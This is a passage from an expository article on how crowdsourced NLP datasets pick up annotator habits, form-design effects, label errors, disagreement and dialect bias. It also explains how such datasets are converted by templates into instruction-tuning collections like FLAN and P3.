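Parmar and colleagues think this is highly unlikely to explain their results, and point out that similar tasks have different dominant patterns. QASC and HotpotQA both require a reader to combine several facts, but the dominant pattern is "What is" in QASC's questions and "In which" in HotpotQA's, and each matches its dataset's guidelines. This evidence is suggestive at best, because QASC covers school science and HotpotQA covers Wikipedia articles, so people might phrase the questions differently anyway.

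Better evidence comes from varying the procedure within a single task. Nangia, Sugawara and colleagues (2021), in *What Ingredients Make for an Effective Crowdsourcing Protocol*, collected reading-comprehension questions in four ways. Workers who received feedback from experts or other workers wrote more "why" questions and fewer "who" and "when" questions than workers who received none. The mix of questions therefore depends at least partly on how the requester runs the task.

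The objection looks stronger for SciQ. In *Crowdsourcing Multiple Choice Science Questions*, Welbl, Liu and Gardner (2017) showed people 100 pairs of questions, one from a real science exam and one written by a crowdworker. They picked out the exam question 55% of the time, not significantly better than guessing. So the individual questions are realistic, but a collection of them can still use one pattern far too often.

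Some datasets have no natural distribution to compare with. In *QA Dataset Explosion*, Rogers, Gardner and Augenstein (2021) distinguish questions people ask to learn something from questions meant to test the reader. Researchers can sample the first kind from search engines and forums. Quoref and DROP contain the second kind, and Parmar and colleagues concede that they know of no natural collection of such complex questions. For these datasets, it makes more sense to ask whether a model that learns from the pattern can also do the rest of the task.

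### How models do outside the pattern

Parmar and colleagues finetuned models on seven of the datasets, using only the training items that contained the dominant pattern, then tested them on items with and without it. They scored answers with F1, which gives partial credit for getting some of the words right. Base-size models averaged 55.9 on items with the pattern and 42.2 on those without it, a relative drop of 24.5%. For large models, the drop was 8.3%, from 54.5 to 50.0.

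The two averages cover different datasets, because only the base figure includes DROP. The specialised model used for DROP fell from 75.7 to 31.8, probably because "How many" questions have numbers as answers, so a model trained only on such questions gets no training examples with a name or a date as the answer. Without DROP, the decline for base-size models is about 16%. The table gives the relative decline over the six remaining datasets for the pretrained models T5 and BART.

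| Model | Trained on pattern items only | Trained on all items |
|---|---|---|
| T5-base | 16% | 10% |
| T5-large | 8% | 3% |
| BART-base | 28% | 10% |
| BART-large | 22% | 10% |

Training on the full training sets shrinks the gap for all four models. Much of the original gap therefore came from training data that lacked other kinds of question, although the larger size of the full sets also helps.

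Parmar and colleagues take the remaining gap as a sign that the pattern inflates test scores, but it could also mean that the other questions are harder. On Quoref, T5-large scored 92.1 on questions with the pattern and 81.1 on questions without it, whether or not it had trained on questions without the pattern. *Coreference Reasoning in Machine Reading Comprehension* (2020) provides more direct evidence that Quoref scores are inflated. It reports that the best Quoref models did considerably worse on a new sample of questions written to represent the task better.

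The results for T5 suggest that a larger model depends less on the finetuning data for skills outside the pattern, perhaps because it learned more of them in pretraining. The BART results give this little support, since the large version was only slightly better when trained on the pattern alone and no better when trained on everything. Two model sizes are also too few to establish a trend. T5-large has 770 million parameters, and many later language models are hundreds of times larger. The gap might disappear or level off in such models, and we can't tell which from these experiments.

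### The design of the form

When workers choose labels instead of writing text, the design of the form can narrow their answers in a similar way. In *Design Choices for Crowdsourcing Implicit Discourse Relations*, Pyatkin, Yung and colleagues (2023) studied how neighbouring sentences relate when no word such as "because" marks the relation. After "Caesar was assassinated", for example, a sentence about civil wars may describe a result or add another event.

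In one study, workers labelled 1,200 sentence pairs using two designs. In the first, they typed a linking word between the sentences and then chose a less ambiguous one from a list. In the second, they turned one sentence into a question that the other answered, starting from a stock phrase such as "What is the result of". Ten workers labelled each pair under each design. The two designs produced at least one label in common for 88% of the pairs, but exactly the same set for only 6%.

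In the linking-word design, workers overused the phrase "despite this" because it fits almost anywhere. The phrase stood for a relation in which the second sentence contradicts an expectation raised by the first. Workers assigned that relation 47 times where trained annotators had not, compared with 15 times in the question design.

The two designs had separate groups of workers, so some of the differences could have come from the people. Yung and Demberg (2024), in *On Crowdsourcing Task Design for Discourse Relation Annotation*, largely dealt with this problem. They started with about 6,500 pairs that workers had labelled by typing any linking word, then had 91 of the same workers and 73 new ones relabel them from a fixed list of 28. The two most common relations, "result" and "conjunction", were twice as frequent with free typing as with the list. Each pair received an average of 4.3 different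 labels with free typing and 6.3 with the list. All 60 returning workers with enough data to compare used a wider range of relations with the list, although they had all done the free version first.

Workers also agreed more when they typed freely. The most popular label received 51% of the votes on average, compared with 40% when they used the list. A requester who judged quality by agreement would have chosen the design that produced the narrower labels.

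In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) ruled out differences between workers as the cause of differing labels by randomly assigning 917 people to five versions of a form. All five versions asked whether the same 3,000 tweets contained hate speech or offensive language. Workers marked 26.8% of tweets as hate speech when both questions were on one screen, and 33.5% when they went through all their tweets for hate speech first and then for offensive language.

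Evidence is mixed on whether models learn patterns specific to one version of an annotation form. Kern and colleagues trained a separate BERT model on the labels from each version, and these models did no better on test labels from their own version than on labels from the others. Pyatkin and colleagues found a much larger effect. On speeches from the European Parliament, their model matched the majority label for 52% of the pairs under the linking-word design it had trained on, but for only 34% under the question design. Leaving the parliamentary speeches out of the training data lowered the match rate by just five points. Part of the gap between the designs arises because workers agreed less under the question design, which makes its majority labels harder to predict.

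### A few people write most of the items

Requesters often deliberately concentrate the work among a few workers. For instance, Dua and colleagues opened DROP to all US workers, then gradually narrowed the pool to those who did the task well. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) examined how this concentration affects three datasets for which they knew who had written each item. Two of these, OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, consist of multiple-choice questions, the first about science and the second about everyday knowledge.

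| Dataset | Items | Workers | Share by the top five workers | Accuracy without worker identifier | Accuracy with worker identifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 402,517 | 380 | 22% | 82.9% | 84.5% |
| OpenBookQA | 5,457 | 84 | 53% | 52.2% | 56.4% |
| CommonsenseQA | 11,096 | 132 | 70% | 53.6% | 55.3% |

Even in MultiNLI, the least concentrated of the three, one person wrote nearly 39,000 hypotheses.

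For the last two columns, Geva and colleagues trained BERT with and without an author ID at the start of each item. The ID improved accuracy on all three datasets, although the gain on CommonsenseQA could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.12). In MultiNLI, workers wrote one hypothesis for each label, so the author's identity alone is almost no help in predicting the label. The ID presumably helps because the same wording can point to different labels depending on who wrote it.

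A model can sometimes recognise a worker from an item alone, without the code. Geva and colleagues also trained BERT to tell which of the top five workers had written an item, or whether somebody else had. They scored this with F1, which combines the share of a worker's items that the model finds with the share of its attributions to that worker that are correct. The scores were between 0.76 and 0.91 for the top five CommonsenseQA workers and 0.8 for the most prolific OpenBookQA worker, but below 0.5 in MultiNLI.

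If models learn the habits of particular workers, they should do worse on examples by workers they have never seen. Geva and colleagues held out all the items by five less productive workers, trained on the rest, and compared the result with a random split of the same size. They repeated this for five such groups per dataset. On OpenBookQA, accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower than on the random split for every group, but these test sets were very small, so the 23-point drop amounts to about ten questions. On the other two datasets, accuracy was lower than on the random split for some groups and higher for others.

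An unfamiliar worker may also write harder questions. To check this, Geva and colleagues held out each of the top five workers in turn, then moved 10% to 30% of that worker's items into the training set, removing other items to keep its size constant. If the questions were only harder, a few more examples from that worker should make little difference. On OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, accuracy rose by 10 to 20 points for all five workers, so the model had been missing something specific to each of them. Accuracy barely changed on MultiNLI, possibly because it has far more items, spread over more people.

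The same concentration occurs in data for AI assistants. The AI company Anthropic reports in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) that roughly 20 crowdworkers produced about 80% of its data. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Köpf, Kilcher and colleagues, 2023) notes that a few "power users" wrote much of its volunteer-made dataset.

### Low-effort strategies

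How much a prolific worker's habits matter depends on what they are. Malaviya, Bhatia and Yatskar (2022), in *Cascading Biases*, paid 73 Mechanical Turk workers to write 1,225 difficult multiple-choice questions about Wikipedia passages, and logged their time and keystrokes. They then looked for signs that a worker was saving effort:

- spending little time or writing little text
- entering the correct answer as the first option
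- taking the answer from the first or last sentence of the passage
- reusing the same words from question to question
- copying from the passage

Malaviya and colleagues averaged these signs for each worker, because none of them is a fault in a single question. They also gave 49 of the workers puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong. Workers who did badly on the puzzles tended to show more of the signs, which suggests that the signs reflect a general preference for quick answers. Neither passage length nor the number of questions workers had already written had much to do with when they saved effort.

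Questions written by the workers who saved the most effort were easier for models that could not do the task properly, such as one that was not given the passage. More of them were also unanswerable, or could be answered by matching words in the question to words in the passage.

These questions also made worse training data. Malaviya and colleagues trained models on questions from the third of workers who scored highest on a given sign, then tested them on questions from everyone else. Accuracy averaged 85.1% across the six signs and one combined score, compared with 87.5% after training on questions from randomly chosen workers.

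Malaviya and colleagues say they also replicated Geva's finding that models do worse on unseen workers, but their numbers do not support this. The model averaged 87.5% on unseen workers, the same as on a random split that ignored who wrote each question. Unseen workers were harder only when the model had been trained on the workers who were saving effort. This may be because Malaviya and colleagues had asked each worker to stop after 32 questions, so no individual could dominate the training set.

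## How wrong, disputed and culturally skewed labels enter the data

Crowdworkers who only choose labels don't add their favourite phrases to the text, but they can choose wrongly, or disagree because the text supports more than one answer. Requesters usually deal with both problems by collecting several labels per item and keeping the most common one. In the survey by Klie and colleagues, 34% of the papers with labelling tasks reported a majority vote, and another 46% did not make clear how the single label was chosen.

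### Majority votes and weighted votes

Suppose a task has two possible labels, and each worker chooses the right one 80% of the time, independently of the others. A majority of three workers is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

$$0.8^3 + 3 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896$$

The same calculation for five workers gives 94.2%, so a few mediocre workers can produce fairly good labels between them.

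Majority voting doesn't remove errors that workers share. If each worker is still 80% accurate overall, but an unclear guideline misleads all of them on the same 10% of items, each is right on 88.9% of the other items. A majority vote of three workers is then right on only 86.9% of all items and a vote of five on 89.0%, and adding more workers can't raise accuracy above 90%. The requester is unlikely to notice, because the workers all agree on the misread items. *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) argues more generally that high agreement is neither necessary nor sufficient for good labels.

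A plain vote also counts a careless worker as much as a careful one. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, proposed a way round this, originally for errors in patient records. Their model gives each worker $w$ a table of error rates $e_w(k \mid c)$, the probability that the worker answers $k$ when the true label is $c$. If $\pi_c$ is the share of items whose true label is $c$, the probability that a particular item has that label, given the workers' answers $y_w$, is

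$$P(c \mid y) \propto \pi_c \prod_w e_w(y_w \mid c)$$

Neither the tables nor the true labels are known at the start, so the procedure estimates them in turn. It can begin with the majority labels and count how often each worker departs from them to get a first version of the tables. It then uses the tables to recalculate the label probabilities, uses those to recalculate the tables, and repeats until the estimates barely change.

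For example, suppose one worker is estimated to be right 95% of the time and two others 60% of the time, whatever the true label, and both labels are equally common. The first worker labels a comment abusive and the other two label it harmless. The weight for "abusive" is 0.95 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.152 and the weight for "harmless" is 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.018, so the probability that the comment is abusive is 89%, even though the majority labelled it harmless. The tables can also correct for a worker's bias. If a worker marks nearly everything as abusive, their "abusive" labels count for little, but their "harmless" labels count for a lot.

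The model does well when a few experts work among many people who answer at random. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) also describes a case where the model does worse than a plain vote, when some workers are expert in only one of two types of item but the model gives them most of the weight on both. The model also doesn't remove a shared misreading. Its formula multiplies the error rates as if the workers erred independently, so workers who misread the guidelines in the same way confirm one another's answers, and a worker who read them correctly looks unreliable.

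Passonneau and Carpenter applied the model to crowdsourced labels for word senses, which cost less than half as much as labels from trained annotators. The method is still rare. Klie and colleagues found only two papers that used it.

### How many labels are wrong

Klie and colleagues rated quality control as excellent in about 25% of the papers they examined and adequate in another 45%, but only 18% reported an error rate. The median reported rate was 6%. Requesters who checked a sample typically looked at about 200 items, so a 6% estimate has a margin of error of roughly three percentage points either way.

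Estimates of how many labels in a dataset are wrong often have bigger problems than random sampling error. The creators of TACRED, a dataset for classifying how two things named in a sentence are related, checked 300 items and estimated that 6.7% were wrong. Other researchers later checked the whole dataset and put the figure at 23.9%. Klie and colleagues present this as a warning about small samples, but chance would explain only about three of the seventeen percentage points between the two estimates. The sample may have been unrepresentative, but more likely the two groups disagreed about what counts as an error.

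Error rates also depend on the unit counted. For CoNLL-2003, a collection of news text with names marked, Klie and colleagues cite an estimate that 6.1% of items in the test set are wrong. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) gives 1.20% for nearly the same data, counted per word across the whole collection. Most words are not part of a name and are easy to label correctly, which lowers the per-word rate. CoNLL-2003 is older than Mechanical Turk, so crowdworkers are not the only people who make such mistakes.

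In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) looked for labelling errors without rechecking every item. They had four language models relabel 160 items from each of four datasets, whose labels record whether one text is factually consistent with another. Where the models' combined answer differed from the original label, two of the researchers judged the item without seeing either.

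| Dataset | Kind of text | Labels the models disputed | Labels the researchers found wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNBM | Summaries | 39.4% | 16.9% |
| BEGIN | Dialogue | 34.4% | 21.2% |
| VitaminC | Claims to verify | 17.5% | 8.1% |
| PAWS | Paraphrases | 22.5% | 6.2% |

Some errors are obvious. In one BEGIN item, the source text describes Hillary Clinton as the Democratic nominee for president in 2016, but the sentence "She is the nominee in 2016" is labelled as not fitting the source. Many other items were harder to judge. The two researchers' first judgements agreed with a kappa of only 0.49, which rose to 0.85 after discussion.

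The percentages are probably too low, since nobody rechecked the items on which the models agreed with the original label. With the corrected labels, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 73% to 83%, which Nahum and colleagues take as a sign that language models are better than reported. The true improvement is probably smaller, because of the same gap in the checking. Each item has only two possible labels, so every correction replaced the original label with the models' combined answer. The corrections could therefore only raise the score of that combined answer, to which GPT-4 had contributed.

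By contrast, DeBERTa, a smaller model finetuned on the original labels, fell from 76% to 73% accuracy and from second to eighth place among nine models. It may have learned some of the datasets' mistakes, which would have raised its score on a test set with the same mistakes, although the one-sided checking would also have contributed to the drop.

Consistent errors are particularly hard to find automatically. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) describes an audit of scanned documents whose labels came from tags that non-specialists had applied during litigation. Seven people spent about two years on the audit and found wrong or doubtful labels on 11.8% of the test pages. A standard detection method, which flags labels that a trained model assigns low probability, put the error rate at 2% to 6% and caught at most 23% of the wrong labels. The model had learned the mistaken convention from the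 training labels, so it assigned high probability to labels that followed it.

The highest recent error rates come from a more specialised task, translating English sentences into formal logic. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) reports errors in about 42% of the items checked in each of two datasets. Correcting the labels raised models' scores by 11 to 23 points. Those rates are weak evidence about ordinary crowdwork, which rarely involves logical notation.

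Klie and colleagues also cite an estimate that up to 30% of the labels are wrong in GoEmotions, a dataset of comments labelled with emotions. Wrong emotion labels are harder to establish than labels that contradict the source text, because two attentive readers can differ over whether a comment expresses annoyance or anger.

### Disagreement that more labels do not settle

If workers disagree only because some make mistakes, their labels should cluster around one answer as more are collected. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, tested this for NLI. For each of about 500 sentence pairs from five datasets, they asked 50 Mechanical Turk workers to rate how likely the second sentence was to be true given the first, using a slider from "definitely not true" to "definitely true".

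After removing unreliable workers, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski set aside ten answers for each pair and fitted two statistical models to the rest. The first treated the answers as noise around a single true value, and the second allowed several clusters. Most pairs had a single consensus, but for 20% of them the second model had another cluster with more than a fifth of the weight. In one such pair, workers disagreed about whether swatting something is necessarily forceful. Where the two models differed, the one with several clusters usually predicted the held-out answers better.

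A second experiment tested whether the split arises because workers lack context and imagine different situations. Workers compared two single words, two sentences, or a paragraph and a sentence. The variance of their answers rose with the amount of context, from 0.34 for words to 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs. Paragraphs are also more tiring to judge, which may have contributed to the increase, and Pavlick and Kwiatkowski call the result preliminary.

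Some of the clusters could come from the form's guidelines, which asked how likely the second sentence was but also told workers to leave the slider in the centre when the first sentence gave no information. Two workers who understood both sentences in the same way might answer differently if one followed the question and the other followed the instruction about the slider.

Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, collected 100 new annotations per item, using the usual three labels. Their dataset, ChaosNLI, includes about 3,100 pairs from the SNLI and MultiNLI development sets for which only three of the original five labels matched. They screened workers with an entry test of five easy items, which about 40% failed, and blocked others who later did badly on control items. Carelessness therefore probably does not explain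 most of the remaining disagreement.

The new majority label differed from the old one for 25% of the selected SNLI pairs and 32% of the selected MultiNLI pairs. These pairs make up 3.8% and 5.1% of the full development sets, which are minimum figures because the other pairs received no new labels.

Two SNLI examples show how different these cases can be. In the first, a woman on a bench is wearing headphones, and the hypothesis is that she is listening to music. The original label was "entailment", but 93 of the 100 new workers chose "neutral". The original label came from an unlucky sample of workers, and more votes corrected it. In the second, a person is gliding with a huge parachute, and the hypothesis is that the person is falling to safety with it. The new workers split 50 to 50 between "entailment" and "neutral", so the original label, also "entailment", was effectively chosen by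 chance. Even if 60% of people would choose one label and 40% another, a majority vote of five would return the minority's answer 32% of the time.

A dataset that keeps one label per item treats the two pairs as equally certain, which affects training. Suppose a model gives "entailment" a probability of 0.99 for the parachute pair and "neutral" 0.01. If the dataset says "entailment", the loss is 0.01 and training pushes the model to be surer still. If the dataset records the even split, the average loss is

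$$-0.5 \log 0.99 - 0.5 \log 0.01 \approx 2.31$$

and training pushes the model towards 0.5 for each label, where the loss reaches its minimum of 0.69.

Keeping only one label per pair also distorts test scores. Nie and colleagues found that the models they tested were about 90% accurate on the pairs workers agreed on most and about 50% accurate on those they agreed on least. A higher score on the disputed pairs may mean only that a model is better at guessing how a small group of workers happened to vote.

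### Dialect and attitudes in toxicity labels

A majority vote hides the fact that an item was doubtful. If the outvoted workers are the people who know the dialect, rather than a random few, it also skews the labels in one direction. The best-studied case is African American English (AAE), a group of dialects common among, but not limited to, Black Americans.

Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, examined two datasets, of 25,000 and 100,000 tweets, that crowdworkers had labelled for toxic language. They used a program to estimate how likely each tweet was to be in African American English, based on its words. This estimate correlated with the label "offensive" in the smaller dataset (r = 0.42) and with "abusive" in the larger one (r = 0.35).

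The correlations alone do not show that workers misjudged the tweets. The smaller dataset's requesters found tweets by searching for terms from a hate-speech list, so its AAE tweets may contain such terms unusually often.

A classifier trained on the smaller dataset nevertheless flagged as offensive many tweets that workers had not, including 46.3% of those in AAE and 9.0% of those in English typical of White users. On a separate set of tweets by users who had reported their race, it was 1.5 times as likely to call a Black user's tweet offensive as a White user's. In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained classifiers on five Twitter datasets and found racial bias in all of them.

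Sap, Card and colleagues tested whether the labelling form contributes by having new workers rate 1,351 tweets in three versions of the task. One group saw only the tweet, another also saw its likely dialect, and the third received a prompt to consider the author's likely race. The table gives the share of "yes" answers for AAE tweets.

| Question | Tweet only | With dialect | With likely race |
|---|---|---|---|
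| Could it offend anyone? | 42.5% | 33.1% | 30.1% |
| Does it offend you? | 26.9% | 23.2% | 18.0% |

All the differences from the first column are statistically significant except the one for dialect in the second row. Some workers may have answered more mildly to avoid seeming prejudiced, as Sap, Card and colleagues acknowledge, and three quarters of the workers were White. The experiment therefore can't establish which set of labels is right, but it shows that adding one piece of information that requesters normally leave off the form can change about one label in ten.

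Workers' attitudes also matter, though much more for some posts than for others. For *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 Mechanical Turk workers to rate 15 posts and answer questions about their beliefs. Workers who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs rated anti-Black posts as less offensive (r = −0.51) and less racist (r = −0.57). They also rated AAE posts as slightly more racist (r = 0.09). Squaring these correlations shows that the workers' score for racist beliefs is associated with 26% to 33% of the variation in ratings for the anti-Black posts, but less than 1% for the AAE posts.

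In a second study, 173 workers rated 571 posts, some of them vulgar, and conservative workers found the AAE posts somewhat more offensive and more racist. Black and White workers did not differ significantly in how they rated AAE in either study. Workers' attitudes therefore seem to be a serious problem for recognising racism but to explain little of the skew against AAE, for which the missing context seems to matter more. Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues suggest recruiting workers who speak AAE, which could still help because a worker's race is only a rough guide to whether they know the dialect.

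### One label or all of them

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski argue that researchers should test NLI models against the full spread of human answers, as do Nie and colleagues. Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues call majority votes inadequate for labelling toxicity and suggest modelling how labels vary between workers or groups. If a dataset is meant to record how people understand language, a single label is inaccurate whenever they disagree. A requester who picks one answer also decides whose reading counts, usually without saying so.

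However, some tasks have right answers. A model should not learn that the Clinton sentence is 40% inconsistent with its source because two workers in five misread it. Klie and colleagues point out that even when no single label is correct, it is often easy to see that a particular label is wrong.

Better guidelines can also settle some disputes. Tai and Li (2026), in *When F1 Is Not Enough*, used language models to label texts under two published sets of labelling rules, and traced some of the errors to vague or conflicting rules. Revising those rules reduced the errors on new texts. Although the labellers were models, vague rules are likely to cause trouble for crowdworkers too.

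Pavlick and Kwiatkowski recount that NLP researchers disagreed about how to define the NLI task before SNLI existed. Some wanted a precise definition of which inferences count, while others wanted a task that feels natural to untrained people. The large crowdworked datasets followed the second approach. Requesters who ask workers for their natural reading have weak grounds for treating a common reading as a mistake.

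A reasonable test is whether the people who disagree would change their minds after hearing each other's reasons. The worker who misread the Clinton sentence surely would. The workers who split over the parachute might not, and two people who differ over an insult may understand each other and still disagree. The test isn't foolproof, since people also give way out of politeness.

Cost limits how many labels a dataset can collect for each item. Nie and colleagues paid up to about five cents a label. At that price, 100 labels for each of SNLI's 570,000 pairs would cost around $2.9 million before platform fees. Requesters who already collect three or five labels per item can publish them all for almost nothing, as Klie and colleagues recommend, and anyone who wants a majority label can still compute it. The SNLI and MultiNLI teams released the individual labels for their development sets, and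 Nie and colleagues used them to choose which pairs to have labelled again.

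## How labelled datasets become instruction data

Once a requester has settled on one label per item, a developer can turn that label into an answer for a language model to learn. Developers usually do this with a template, a short text with gaps for an item's fields, which they can apply to a whole dataset. Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, converted 62 existing datasets this way because creating instruction data for that many tasks from scratch would have taken too many resources. They called the resulting model FLAN, and people now also use the name for the data.

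### One item before and after conversion

In one SNLI pair, the premise describes a man inspecting a uniform and the hypothesis is "The man is sleeping". The dataset stores the pair's label, "contradiction", as the number 2. The template below is one that Wei and colleagues used for ANLI, a similar dataset.

| Stage | Text |
|---|---|
| Original fields | Premise: A man inspects the uniform of a figure in some East Asian country. Hypothesis: The man is sleeping. Label: 2 |
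| Template | {premise} Based on the paragraph above can we conclude that "{hypothesis}"? Options: Yes / It's impossible to say / No |
| Finished instruction | A man inspects the uniform of a figure in some East Asian country. Based on the paragraph above can we conclude that "The man is sleeping."? Options: Yes / It's impossible to say / No |
| Answer | No |

Only the answer counts towards the loss, and it has two tokens, the word "No" and the end marker. The instruction has roughly 45.

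The template copies the crowdworker's sentence unchanged, replaces the numeric label with a word, adds a request and lists the permitted answers. It drops any record of how the workers voted.

Any link between the worker's wording and the label therefore survives. Developers pick a template at random, without looking at the item, so for a word $w$, a label $y$ and a template $t$,

$$P(y \mid w, t) = P(y \mid w)$$

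Román Jaimes's counts show how much such a link can be worth. In SNLI, 86% of the hypotheses with "is sleeping" are contradictions. Suppose the other two labels share the remaining 14% equally. A model that gives each of the three answers the same probability has an average loss of log 3, or about 1.10, on the answer word. A model that ignores the premise but has learned the three percentages has a loss of

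$$-0.86 \log 0.86 - 2 \times 0.07 \log 0.07 \approx 0.50$$

The phrase alone removes more than half of the loss, exactly as it would have done before the conversion.

Some templates make the clue harder to use. If the question is whether the second sentence contradicts the first, the right answer for the sleeping man becomes "Yes", and a model has to combine the clue with the wording of the question. Wei and colleagues wrote ten templates per dataset, hoping to prevent overfitting to any one of them. To their surprise, going from one template to ten made almost no difference to performance on unseen tasks.

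Wei and colleagues finetuned one model with instructions and another on bare inputs and outputs. On four groups of unseen tasks, the first averaged 55.2 and the second 37.3. So a model can learn a good deal about following requests from the few words added by a template, which leaves the rest of the item unchanged.

Templates carry errors from a dataset into instruction data as easily as they carry annotators' habits. Wei and colleagues print a sample translation item whose English sentence is about the town of Nordenham, while the German "translation" describes a 30-metre difference in height at Loyermoor. They may have introduced the mismatch when preparing the table, but a template would convert a mismatched pair from the dataset in the same way as a correct one.

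### Templates that turn the task around

Up to three of FLAN's ten templates for each dataset reverse the task, for example by asking the model to write a film review instead of asking whether a review is positive. A reversed template for SNLI might ask for a sentence that the caption rules out, which is nearly the request the SNLI workers received, with "The man is sleeping" as the answer.

Reversing a template changes which words count towards the loss. The worker's sentence moves from the input to the target output, where it replaces the one-word label. Training then raises the probability of every token in that sentence, which directly teaches the model how crowdworkers write contradictions. If a developer picks at random among ten templates for each example and three are reversed, about 30% of a dataset's examples will have the worker's sentence as the target.

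Developers have a good reason to keep these templates. In *The Flan Collection*, Longpre, Hou and colleagues (2023) trained a three-billion-parameter model on a later and larger set of converted data. The model scored 50.3 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, when trained with reversed tasks and 41.7 when trained without them. Reversal had no such benefit on tasks that were in the training data.

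### Worker guidelines as instructions

FLAN's instructions are typically one sentence long, and Wei and colleagues contrast them with the detailed text that crowdworkers get. An earlier collection, Natural Instructions, used such text, adapting the guidelines of nine crowdworked datasets into 61 narrowly defined tasks. *Cross-Task Generalization via Natural Language Crowdsourcing Instructions* (2021) introduced the collection, with the aim of building models that can do a new task after reading such guidelines.

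In some tasks, the model does the same writing job as the crowdworkers, such as making up a question or a wrong answer. For Quoref, the model's input includes an edited version of the guidelines given to the 21 workers, with sample questions, and training raises the probability of the questions those workers wrote. A phrase such as "What is the name of the" can appear in both the instruction and the target output. FLAN's version of a dataset includes the data produced under the guidelines, but not the guidelines themselves.

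The longer text has the advantage of giving the model the requester's guidelines, including any rule that is not evident from the finished items. The drawback is that it also gives the model the requester's examples, which seem to have narrowed what the workers wrote.

### The main collections

The best-known collections appeared within about 18 months of each other. The counts of tasks and examples below are mostly estimates by Longpre and colleagues, who warn that every project defines a task differently.

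| Collection | Released | Tasks or datasets | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Instructions | April 2021 | 61 tasks | 620,000 |
| FLAN | September 2021 | 62 datasets | 4.4 million |
| P3, as used for T0 | October 2021 | 62 datasets | 12 million |
| Super-Natural Instructions | April 2022 | 1,613 tasks | 5 million |
| Flan Collection | October 2022 | 1,836 tasks | 15 million |

P3, the Public Pool of Prompts, came from an open call to researchers. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (Sanh, Webson and colleagues, 2021) reports that 36 people contributed and that the pool grew to 2,073 templates for 177 datasets, an average of 11.7 per dataset. The organisers asked for variety and set few rules beyond grammatical, understandable English. They then trained a model, T0, on part of the pool. They excluded all NLI datasets from its training so that they could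 test it on a task it hadn't been trained on, so T0 can't have picked up SNLI's artefacts from its instruction tuning.

Wei and colleagues were similarly strict. They sorted their datasets into clusters of related tasks and, for each cluster they wanted to test, trained a separate version of FLAN without it. Whether a version of FLAN was trained on SNLI therefore depends on which cluster they left out.

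Both teams also had to keep the largest datasets from dominating the training mix. Wei and colleagues took at most 30,000 training examples from each dataset and capped each dataset's sampling weight at 3,000. SNLI therefore gets a weight of 3,000 and CB, an NLI dataset with 200 training examples, gets a weight of 200, a ratio of 15 to 1. Weighting by size alone would make the ratio well over 2,000 to 1. Sanh and colleagues treated any dataset with more than 500,000 examples as if it had 500,000 divided by its number of templates, so a dataset with ten templates counted as 50,000 examples.

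A cap on examples weakens faint artefacts more than strong ones. FLAN's 30,000 examples are about 5% of SNLI. The common word in the earlier example occurs 10,000 times in the full dataset, 38% of them in neutral hypotheses. In the smaller sample it would occur about 530 times, and its $z$ in the test by Gardner and colleagues would fall from 9.9 to 2.3, well below the threshold of roughly 5. "Is sleeping" would still occur nearly 200 times, with a $z$ of about 16. Other datasets in the mix can partly restore the weakened artefacts, since the people who wrote MultiNLI had similar habits.

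Super-Natural Instructions expanded the earlier collection to more than 1,600 tasks, some in languages other than English. Longpre and colleagues then merged it with FLAN and P3 and added data for step-by-step reasoning, dialogue and programming. To decide how much of each source to use, they started from an equal mix and left out one source at a time. Leaving out the original FLAN data lowered the MMLU score from 47.3 to 45.7, while leaving out Super-Natural Instructions, which has by far the most tasks, lowered it only to 46.8. The final mix gave 46% of the weight to FLAN with the new dialogue and programming data, 28% to P3 and 25% to Super-Natural Instructions.

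These collections overlap heavily. Longpre and colleagues estimate that 94% of the tasks in OPT-IML, a rival collection with over 2,000 tasks, are also in theirs. Researchers who compare models trained on different collections are therefore often comparing models trained on the same crowdworked datasets. An artefact in a popular dataset could also have reached most of the openly documented instruction-tuned models of the time.

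### How much of it crowdworkers wrote

By a rough count based on how each dataset was made, crowdworkers wrote at least some of the text in about 20 of FLAN's 62 datasets, or a third. These include SNLI, MultiNLI, SQuAD, DROP and OpenBookQA. In a handful of others, such as the film-review dataset SST-2, crowdworkers only chose labels or checked items. Much of the rest is existing text. Eight of the datasets are translations, and most of the eleven summarisation datasets pair news articles or other published texts with existing summaries or headlines. Because the mixing weights are capped, crowd-written datasets probably also make up about a third of what the model trains on.

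The crowdworked share of Natural Instructions is 100%, by design. In T0's training data it is perhaps two fifths of the datasets, many of which are crowdworked question-answering sets. Those sets tend to be small, though, and under T0's much higher cap, a set of 10,000 questions counts for far less than a few hundred thousand product reviews. For the merged Flan Collection, a third is a reasonable guess, with a wide margin of error because the 1,613 tasks of Super-Natural Instructions vary so much.

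These shares are best read as a limit on the artefacts that come from workers writing text to order, not as a measure of all the artefacts in the data. Product reviews have their own regularities, and labels can be skewed even when workers only chose them.

### Where the data is now

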